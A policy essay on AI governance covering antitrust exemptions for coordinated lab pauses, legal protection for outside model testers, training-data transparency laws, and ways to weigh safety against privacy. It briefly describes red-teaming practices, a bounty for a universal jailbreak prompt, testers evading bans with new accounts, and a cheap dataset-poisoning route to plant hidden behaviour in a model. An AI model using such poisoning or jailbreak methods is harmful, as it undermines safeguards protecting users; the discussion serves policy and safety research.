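A judge also cannot usually dismiss a lawsuit at the start because of a defence that depends on disputed facts, so the labs would probably have to hand over internal documents and explain their motives under oath. The bill would improve their chances of winning but might not prevent the lawsuit. It would help more against state governments, because its definition of antitrust law, taken from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, includes state laws.

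**Injunction.** The US attorney general could ask a court to stop the pause. The exemption would not protect the labs if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the attorney general showed that the pause was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The attorney general might argue, for example, that a foreign developer would catch up. By one estimate, China's best open-weight model is about three months behind, so a 90-day pause that bound only American labs could remove most of their lead.

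The attorney general could not use this clause against a pause that reduced risk slightly but harmed customers greatly. The bill tests the labs' motives strictly but does not require the benefit to justify the harm to competition. Felstead's proposal in March was stricter on this point. An existing law on joint research excludes agreements that restrict output, and he would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, but only through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Adding an expiry date and delayed publication of the notice would bring the Schiff-Banks bill closer to his proposal without delaying the labs' response in an emergency.

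### The same pause in Europe

An American exemption would not bind the European Union. EU competition law applies to agreements made elsewhere if they have substantial effects in the EU. This pause would have such effects if it delayed models for European customers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Article 101 covers agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the Commission does not need to prove its effects. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a plan by Irish beef processors to cut capacity by about a quarter, although the industry was in crisis and the government had supported the plan.

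In a 2021 case closer to AI, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on how far to develop a technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had avoided competing to clean it more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The labs in the example would also be agreeing to hold back technical development, but their aim would be to reduce harm, while the carmakers held back a technology that reduced it.

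EU law gives the labs a way to make this argument. Under Article 101(3), even an agreement with a harmful object can be lawful if it meets four conditions, which the companies have to prove:

| Condition | How it might apply to the 90-day pause |
|---|---|
| It improves production or promotes technical or economic progress | The labs would point to the safeguards they developed during the pause |
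| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Subscribers would be safer too, though most of the people protected might not be customers |
| The restriction is indispensable | The labs would have to show that no lab could safely wait alone, and that 30 days would not have been enough |
| It does not eliminate competition | The labs would have to keep competing on price and service with their existing models |

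The Commission has accepted a similar argument before. In 1999 it allowed manufacturers with more than 95 per cent of European washing machine sales to agree to stop making their least efficient models. It found that the benefits to society, including less pollution, would be more than seven times the extra cost of buying the better machines. A pause by the labs would differ because it would hold back their best products, and its benefits would be much harder to measure.

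In a 2002 case about Dutch lawyers, the Court of Justice set out another exception for restrictions needed for a legitimate public aim. In 2023 it ruled that this exception does not cover agreements whose object is to harm competition, so it probably would not help the labs.

Constantin wrote that companies seeking a waiver in Europe have "nobody to ask", which is mostly right. Until 2004 they could ask the Commission to exempt an agreement, but now they have to judge for themselves whether it meets the four conditions. They can still ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but its answer does not bind national courts.

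### Exemption, guidance, a legal duty or no change?

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest. Labs can delay their own models, give evaluators access and carry out joint research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without one.

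This position deserves to be taken seriously. In two 2026 articles, Felstead shows that labs worry about antitrust law but does not identify a pause that a lab abandoned because of it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. But existing law gives little protection to labs that want a binding pause, the measure most likely to fail without an agreement.

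New guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would reduce the uncertainty without a vote in Congress. The agencies could confirm that labs may share test results and incident reports, and say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Labs can also request a business review, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. The agencies can answer such questions quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020, they promised answers about health projects within seven days. But guidance does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the four consumers in *Buist* from suing.

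An antitrust exemption would let competing AI companies agree to a slowdown that binds all of them. It suits a danger that appears suddenly, because the companies could act the same day and Congress could not. Critics worry that companies with most of the market would decide when customers get better products, and that outsiders could not easily tell a safety pause from a commercial one. How serious these problems are depends on the exemption's wording. Protecting conversations about a specific danger would do little harm to competition, but protecting agreements of unlimited length to hold back models would do much more. The Schiff-Banks bill covers both.

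A legal duty to stop would remove the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Labs may lobby together for such a law. In *Noerr* (1961), which involved railways that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit companies from jointly trying to influence legislation, even if they want to hurt their rivals. A law would also bind labs that refuse to join an agreement, which would solve the problem in the two-lab example without a private penalty.

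Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Legislators would also have to decide in advance which abilities should trigger a pause, and their list could become outdated as quickly as a compute threshold. They could instead let a regulator order a short pause when it found a danger on a set list. The regulator would have to publish its reason, and companies could quickly appeal to a court. The export order against Anthropic in June worked within a day, but the government had published no criteria for it.

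## Do copyright and trade secrets stop outsiders from testing models?

A lab can pause only over a danger that someone has found, and outsiders sometimes look for dangers where its own staff do not. In late 2023 Reid Southen, a film concept artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from famous films. According to an article he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account to continue. Companies can also ban people who test models for dangerous abilities. American researchers who wanted legal protection for such testing turned first to copyright law.

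### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law, enacted in 1998, forbids getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress had films and software in mind, but AI models also run on copyrighted software, usually behind a login. The ban can apply even if someone copies nothing, and a company can claim $200 to $2,500 for each violation.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence shows that it meets the conditions, which include harm to lawful uses of the works.

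IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reported that Jonathan Weiss had requested an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The proposal grew to cover "trustworthiness" research, which included testing whether models produce sexually explicit or infringing material. Film, app and news industry groups opposed it, warning of piracy and more cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024). The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which supports security researchers, replied by citing an open letter about the lack of legal protection, signed by many researchers, as evidence of a chilling effect.

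The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201 (Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had taken a different view. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said the decision did not judge the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

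If the Librarian had granted the exemption, Midjourney could not have sued Southen under section 1201, but it could still have closed his accounts, because the model runs on Midjourney's computers. The exemption would also not have protected anyone who distributed a tool for breaking digital locks, since the Librarian can exempt only the act of breaking them.

Supporters therefore took some comfort from the refusal. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council welcomed the Office's explanation as confirmation that common testing techniques, such as sending a model prompts meant to trick it, do not in themselves violate section 1201.

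Section 1201 still matters when a model runs on the tester's own device and the developer has locked it, such as in a phone app. An existing exemption lets people break such locks for good-faith security research, but it does not clearly cover research into bias. For a model on a company's servers, the exemption requires the company's permission. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, the computer scientists Blaze and Bellovin asked the Copyright Office to keep the exemption.

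The current exemption will probably continue until October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026 that the Register would recommend renewing every current exemption except one on medical devices. The Office sorted requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, but it is unclear whether any of them concerns AI testing. Supporters have until 7 December to send their first evidence. The 2024 refusal was based on who controls the platforms, so a new request would need different evidence to succeed.

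### Terms of service and safe harbours

The larger obstacle is the contract that users accept when they open an account. Developers' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what safety testers do. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that blocked researchers sometimes open new accounts or disguise their connection to continue testing. They then risk liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, particularly if the company has told them to stay away. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

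In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Because attackers could claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet testers in advance, or that companies could offer an independent appeal after a ban. An appeal suits people like Southen better, because he had no institution to vouch for him.

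Several companies already had safe-harbour policies for reports of security flaws, but some kept sole discretion over what counted as good faith, which gives little protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass the company. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service, but adoption is voluntary.

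Companies also pay testers directly. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous biology questions with one universal prompt. Applicants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public would learn only what OpenAI chose to publish.

The EU has gone further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which asks developers of models with systemic risk to give independent evaluators free access. Signatories also promise not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the models and publishing the findings. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. However, it protects evaluators whom the developer has accepted, and signing is voluntary.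 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The United States does not seem to have an equivalent law. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but not outside testers.

### What authors and testers want to know about training data

Authors want to know whether a developer trained on their books, because they cannot easily sue or ask for a fee without evidence. Testers want to know whether the training data included dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. They also want to know whether it included their test questions, because a model that has seen the answers can look more capable than it is.

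In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the training-data summary that the AI Act requires. California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required a training-data summary since 1 January 2026. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists the main items the California summary must include.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
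|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones | Developers of generative AI that Californians can publicly use |
| Websites | The top 10 per cent of scraped domains, by amount of content; a shorter list for small companies | The sources or owners of datasets, with no list of websites |
| Copyright | Whether the provider has licensed data, and how it respects opt-outs | Whether the data include protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed data |
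| Personal data | Whether the provider used data from its own users | Whether the data include personal information |
| Penalty | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the statute itself |

Neither summary gives authors or testers much of the information they want. European rules would require a developer that scraped 15 million websites to name 1.5 million of them. That list would include a large newspaper's site but probably not a novelist's small one. A novelist whose book came from a pirate library would see only a general description of the source. A tester might learn that the developer scraped a site where programmers share code, but not whether the test questions were on it.

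In *Key Issues* (2026), sent to the Commission in October, the licensing non-profit Creative Commons asked for best practices and mechanisms to implement the template. It also asked the EU to let researchers share the datasets they copy for text and data mining, so that others can reproduce their work. European law does not clearly let scientists publish such datasets, so copyright can stop one scientist from checking another's results.

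More detail would help attackers as well as authors. The public dataset LAION-5B consists of links to nearly six billion images. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford confirmed that more than 1,000 of them showed child sexual abuse. He could check this because the list was public, but anyone else could have used it to find the same images. LAION withdrew the dataset and later published a version without 2,236 suspect links.

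Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that some web addresses in public image datasets had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to replace 0.01 per cent of the images in one dataset. Other research had suggested that this share could be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

The documents that a developer removes from its training data can be the most sensitive. When Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts on biological threats, the texts they removed amounted to a reading list for someone planning an attack. A developer can publish the number of documents it removed and describe its method without releasing the list.

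### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025. In the complaint, it argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Its main argument is that forced publication takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that it also brought claims under the First and Fourteenth Amendments.

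The CAIDP, a policy centre that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from others. That is a fair criticism of xAI's attitude to authors but a weak legal argument, because a selection of public material can itself be a trade secret. A rival that learned exactly which sources xAI had chosen, and in what proportions, could avoid expensive experiments.

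AB 2013 requires much less than that. On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement but found its property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

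xAI appealed, calling his decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. In July Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supported California on behalf of the group and 28 scholars and civil society organisations. Observers expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026, but it does not seem to have done so by early December.

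Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, as Julius Hattingh noted in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. This suggests that developers can comply without revealing much, but it may also mean the summaries are too general to be useful.

An older case suggests that confidential disclosure would be easier to defend. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation if it published data it had promised to keep secret. A law that gave evaluators access under strict confidentiality would not make such data public, so xAI's argument against it would be much weaker.

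### Letting only the findings out

A confidential check could answer both the authors' question and the testers'. The same method would work for either:

1. The tester and the developer agree on a question, such as how many of 1,000 biology test questions appear in the training data.
2. The tester writes a search program and tries it on invented data in the same format.
3. The developer checks that the program cannot copy out the data.
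4. The program runs on the real data, on computers with no outside connection.
5. Both sides check the results for secrets, and the tester publishes them.

Suppose the program finds 300 of the 1,000 questions in the data. The model answers 90 per cent of those correctly but only 50 per cent of the other 700, so its overall score of 62 per cent probably overstates its knowledge. The tester can publish these numbers without revealing any documents. An authors' society could use the same program to search for 1,000 sentences from its members' books.

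The developer would have to limit the number of searches, because a rival posing as an author could submit a million website names and reconstruct the list of sources from the answers. The tester also has to know that the developer has not removed the pirated books before the inspection. If the developer deposits a digital fingerprint of the data before training, the tester can detect any later change because the changed data will have a different fingerprint. The fingerprint alone does not prove that the developer trained the model on that data. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways to test this in 2023, but did not claim to catch every kind of cheating.

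Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that evaluators need to do more than send a model questions. They also need to examine its internal workings and train it further, since it may have a hidden ability that a little extra training brings out. Developers are reluctant to hand over the weights because a thief could steal them from the evaluator, so here too it is safer for the evaluator to test the model where the developer keeps it.

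People have tried parts of this approach. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News search its training data on virtual machines that it controlled. After the lawyers and their experts had searched for more than 150 hours, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the results stored on one machine. The engineers recovered much of the data but not the original file names and folders, and the publishers said they had lost a week's work. Outsiders can therefore inspect a frontier developer's data without taking a copy away, but they need their own secure record of what they find.

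The non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AISI in which they tested a model inside a sealed area of a processor, so that neither side had to reveal its model or test questions to the other. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and public biology questions, so the pilot showed that the method works but not that it is practical for a model hundreds of times larger.

Evaluators have had the deepest access to frontier models under confidentiality agreements. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, see the model's reasoning, and it answered questions about the model's training. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the routes METR examined. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

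A developer has good reason to check a report for trade secrets or dangerous details before publication, but it could also use that review to soften an unwelcome conclusion. The EU code limits this by letting signatories delay publication by at most 30 working days, except in exceptional cases. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This will benefit the public much more if evaluators can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval.

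## How should policymakers choose when the aims cannot all be met?

Some conflicts between aims can be resolved with technology, such as sealed computers that let an outsider check training data without taking a copy. Others remain however a system is designed. For example, a provider cannot both keep a conversation and delete it. Policymakers then have to decide which aim to put first, and the several methods for deciding can lead to opposite answers about the same rule.

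Suppose a government proposes that AI providers must keep, for 90 days, every conversation that their software flags as a possible attempt to make a biological weapon. Investigators could then look back at a user's earlier questions if later ones became more alarming or an attack happened. If the software flagged 10,000 conversations a day, providers would hold about 900,000 at any time, almost all from students, scientists and people who were just curious.

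The rule mainly sets safety against privacy, but it also affects competition and copyright. Small providers would have to pay for secure storage, and a publisher suing a provider could ask the court for the stored conversations, as the publishers suing OpenAI did.

### Ranking the aims in advance

Legislators can rank the aims so that a lower one counts only after a rule has fully served the one above it. The philosopher John Rawls called this a lexical order in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), because dictionaries compare the second letters of words only when the first letters match. He wanted to stop governments from trading basic liberties for economic gains.

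Policymakers have good reason to put preventing catastrophe first, because people who die in a pandemic lose every other right as well. They also have good reason to put fundamental rights first, because otherwise officials can always name a danger to justify reading people's conversations. If the order is fixed either way, companies know what to expect, and lobbyists find it harder to bargain away the first aim.

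But a strict ranking gives the first aim unlimited weight. If safety came first, the 90-day rule would pass even if it cut the chance of an attack by only one in a billion, and a 900-day rule might be better still. The rule would fail if privacy came first, even if it were certain to stop an attack. Putting "fundamental rights" first would not settle most of the ranking in the EU, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects life, personal data, intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), notes that the GDPR's preamble describes data protection as "not an absolute right".

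Existing laws set milder priorities. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact apart from narrow exceptions, such as one that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to comply with the GDPR when they share data as the Act requires. National security gets priority through exemptions, since neither the GDPR nor the AI Act covers a member state's own security work. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that EU privacy law still applies when a state orders companies to keep data for that work.

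A priority clause establishes which law prevails, but the conflict may remain. If the EU added the 90-day duty to the AI Act, providers would still need a legal ground under the GDPR. They could cite their new legal obligation, but this ground applies only if the obligation is proportionate, which judges would have to decide.

### Comparing expected harms

A government could instead compare the harm the rule is likely to prevent with what it costs. In the example of testing small companies' models, the rule's benefit exceeds its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than the yearly privacy cost divided by the harm a catastrophe would cause. With a privacy cost of $100 million a year and a harm of $1 trillion, the rule would have to cut that chance by more than 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

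| Yearly privacy cost | Break-even if the harm is $100 billion | If the harm is $1 trillion | If the harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Plausible harms vary even more than the table shows. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. For a harm that large, the rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance by 1 in 160,000. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and did roughly $1 billion of damage. For attacks on that scale, the rule would have to cut the yearly chance by 10 percentage points.

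Whether the rule can reduce the chance of an attack enough to break even also depends on how high that chance is to begin with. If a trillion-dollar attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the rule has to prevent a tenth of such attacks to break even. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it has to prevent all of them, and at 1 in 20,000 its costs exceed its benefits even if it works perfectly. The government should also count only what the law adds to existing practice. Where a provider already keeps flagged conversations for 30 days, the rule helps only with attackers whose revealing questions are between 31 and 90 days old.

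The loss of privacy is just as hard to value. Valuing it at $100 million would work out to about $27 for each of the 3.65 million conversations that providers would store in a year, but this kind of privacy has no market price. The value people put on privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In a 2013 study, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. About half of those who received an anonymous $10 card refused to swap it for a $12 card that would track their purchases. Of those who started with the $12 card, only about one in ten gave up the extra $2 for anonymity. Customers with zero data retention would therefore probably put a higher value on the privacy lost under the 90-day rule than people whose conversations providers already store.

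The best argument for the calculation is that it shows when a disagreement affects the decision. If the break-even point is a reduction of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, an expert who expects the rule to reduce it by 1 in 500 and another who expects 1 in 5,000 should both support the rule. If the second expert instead expects 1 in 50,000, the government needs better evidence about that estimate more than it needs a debate about principles.

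That evidence may not exist. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 1 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The chance that a chatbot helps cause a pandemic is only one part of that total risk, and the share of such attacks that keeping old records would prevent is even more uncertain.

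When a potential harm is large enough, even a tiny, unprovable reduction in its probability can justify almost any rule. Supporters of several rules can also claim the same benefit. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, ten rules that each cut it by 1 in 10,000 would eliminate it on paper. Supporters of any further rule could still claim a cut of 1 in 10,000, even though there would be no risk left to remove.

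The calculation also does not account for how the cost is distributed. The total is the same whether 3.65 million people each have one conversation stored or 23,000 biologists each have three stored every week. In the second case, each biologist would bear a cost of more than $4,000 a year without consent or compensation. Someone who regards confidentiality as a right would object even if the total benefit were much larger than the cost, just as most people would object to convicting an innocent person to deter crime.

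### Testing for proportionality

Under the EU's proportionality test, judges ask whether a limit on a right is suitable, necessary and not excessive. The limit must also respect the right's essence, the core that no public benefit can justify removing. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice applied the test to data that companies process because a law requires it. It held that the law must serve the public interest in a proportionate way, and that the companies may process only what is strictly necessary.

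The closest precedents concern telephone and internet records. A 2006 EU directive made telecoms companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and where, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, largely because it covered everyone, including people with no link to serious crime. In 2020 the court allowed states to order such blanket retention for a limited time, but only when they face a serious and genuine threat to national security.

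The 90-day rule is much narrower than the 2006 directive because it covers only flagged conversations, but those conversations reveal what people said. The court found that the directive did not affect the essence of the right to privacy because companies did not keep the content of messages, so that reasoning would not support the 90-day rule.

To pass the test, the government would have to show that old conversations have helped investigators find attackers, and explain why it chose 90 days. If past cases showed that the useful questions almost always came within the previous month, the other 60 days would be unnecessary. The government could more easily defend having the provider, rather than the customer, store the conversations. Under the *Meta* judgment, a less intrusive method defeats a company's claim of necessity only if it would work "just as effectively", and storage under a customer's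 control works less well when the customer is the danger.

The advantage of this test over a ranking or a single calculation is that it pushes drafters to improve the rule. Judges might reject keeping all flagged conversations for 90 days but accept keeping the most serious ones for 30. The last step is the weak point, because judges who agree on every fact can still disagree about what is excessive. The test can also come too late. Telecoms companies were subject to the 2006 directive for eight years before the court struck it down.

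### Preferring mistakes that can be undone

When nobody knows the probabilities, a government can choose the option that would be easiest to reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own. In their example, a government that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but it cannot restore the valley after building.

The same reasoning supports a delay before developers publish the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. It also seems to support the 90-day rule, because a provider can delete conversations that it turns out not to need but cannot recover deleted ones after an attack. However, leaks cannot be undone either, and the rule may be difficult to repeal once the police and private litigants have begun to rely on the archive. The weak point of this approach is that almost every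 option is irreversible in some way.

An expiry date makes the rule easier to undo. Suppose the rule costs $100 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The rule has a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 50% chance of cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, which would save $500 million a year on average. Over ten years, a permanent rule would have an expected net benefit of $1.5 billion. If a review after two years could show whether the rule works, legislators would drop a useless one and save eight years of its cost, raising the expected net benefit to $1.9 billion.

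The review would need more evidence than whether an attack had happened. If the rule cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no attack in two years would be 99.9 per cent with the rule and 99.8 per cent without it. Legislators could look, for example, at how many confirmed cases investigators solved using conversations more than 30 days old, but they would have to require providers to count these cases from the start.

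### Coordinating without a ranking

In *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, rejects any hierarchy. He borrows the idea of polyphony from music, in which several melodies stay distinct but fit together. He wants antitrust, copyright, privacy law and the right of publicity (a person's control over the commercial use of their name, face or voice) to work in "coordinated, non-hierarchical interplay".

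Under Lim's approach, each body of law would keep its own logic, and a cross-agency task force including the FTC, the Copyright Office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would look for conflicts between them. Lim also favours sandboxes, in which companies try out a practice under regulators' supervision, and points to Singapore's sandbox for privacy technologies.

His best argument is that agencies working alone make avoidable mistakes. A privacy agency may unknowingly write a rule that entrenches the largest companies, and a court may count the same harm twice, under copyright and antitrust law. His approach would raise useful questions about the 90-day rule early. The FTC, which deals with both privacy and competition, could ask how a small provider would pay for the storage. A few providers could run the filter in a sandbox for six months and report how many innocent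 biologists it flagged.

But catastrophic safety is not among his four bodies of law, so the task force would have no rules of its own on the aim behind the 90-day rule. Without a hierarchy, it would also have no way to end a dispute if the privacy experts still wanted deletion after six months and the security experts still wanted storage.

### Where the answers differ

The table applies each approach to three versions of the rule, again assuming that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. In the last version, providers keep every conversation for 90 days, at a privacy cost of $3 billion a year.

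| Approach | Flagged conversations; chance falls by 1 in 5,000 | Flagged conversations; chance falls by 1 in 50,000 | Every conversation; chance falls by 1 in 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost and expected saving | $100 million; $200 million | $100 million; $20 million | $3 billion; $4 billion |
| Safety first | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Privacy first | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Expected harm | Adopt | Reject | Adopt |
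| Proportionality | Probably adopt, if a shorter period would not work | Probably reject | Reject, except perhaps in an emergency |
| Reversible mistakes | Adopt with an expiry date | Run a short trial at most | Reject, because a leak would expose everyone |
| Lim's coordination | Agencies negotiate | Agencies negotiate | Agencies negotiate |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to keep every conversation. Doing so would cost $2.9 billion a year more than the narrow rule in the second column and save $3.8 billion more, so the calculation favours it. A European court would probably still reject it, because it would treat everyone as a suspect. Someone who trusts the calculation could reply that cutting the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 250 would prevent a very large danger. Better data would not end this disagreement, because it is about values.

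The narrow rule with the larger benefit does well under most of the approaches, so legislators who disagree about principles can look for a version that each can accept for their own reasons. The approaches also compensate for each other's weaknesses. Judges can use the break-even calculation as a scale in the last step of the proportionality test, and the test blocks rules that produce a net benefit on average by sacrificing innocent people.

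### A statute that sets terms for three aims

Congress dealt with security, privacy and competition together in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act lets companies warn each other and the government about cyberattacks by sharing defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that sends malicious software. It allows this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so security has priority over any conflicting rule, whereas the AI Act's clause preserves the GDPR.

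The priority comes with conditions, which the U.S. Code sets out:

| Aim | What the statute gives | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Companies may monitor their own systems and share threat information | They must protect the information they receive |
| Privacy | Companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat | The duty covers only what a company knows to be personal when it shares |
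| Competition | Sharing threat information does not violate antitrust law | The exemption covers only help against cyber threats, and price-fixing and boycotts remain illegal |

The statute also requires courts to promptly dismiss claims against companies over monitoring or sharing that followed its rules. This protection is stronger than the one in the Schiff-Banks bill on joint pauses, which would require labs to prove their motives as a defence. Government agencies also may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules. Without this restriction, a company might keep quiet about an attack that exposed its own faults.

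Privacy gets the weakest protection of the three. A company can rely on software to remove personal details and need not remove any it fails to recognise. But sharing is voluntary, and agencies' reports to Congress every two years must cover how well their procedures remove irrelevant personal information (U.S. Code).

The law has an expiry date and has already lapsed twice. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again for four days at the end of January 2026. Congress then renewed it through September (Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). After a further extension, it is due to expire on 11 December.

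Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years and the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups urged Congress on 1 November to adopt the longer renewal, arguing that AI lets attackers exploit software flaws "at machine speed".

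The main obstacle to a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is a separate dispute over online speech. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" so far, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from sharing. He also wants Congress to add definitions covering distillation attacks.

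A drafter of the 90-day rule could copy the statute's method, because it gives each aim something specific. An expiry date would still make sense, but a single senator should not be able to end the rule by blocking a vote. For example, the rule could continue for six months if legislators fail to vote on time, and it could require providers to delete everything they hold when it ends.

### Who should decide?

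Courts hear both sides and give reasons, but they decide only the case in front of them. The users whose chats Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep could not join the lawsuit. Courts also have to apply existing law, so American judges refuse to weigh safety against competition under antitrust law.

A single AI regulator could act faster and apply one standard. But its officials would face more blame for one attack than for thousands of needless privacy intrusions, so they would tend to favour safety. Companies would also need to capture only one agency. Lancieri adds that governments use privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, so a national regulator might favour domestic developers over everyone else.

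Several regulators can share a decision, as in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Meta from combining Facebook users' data with data from Instagram and other websites without the users' consent. Meta objected that a competition authority had no authority to apply the GDPR. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a competition authority may find a GDPR breach if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of market power.

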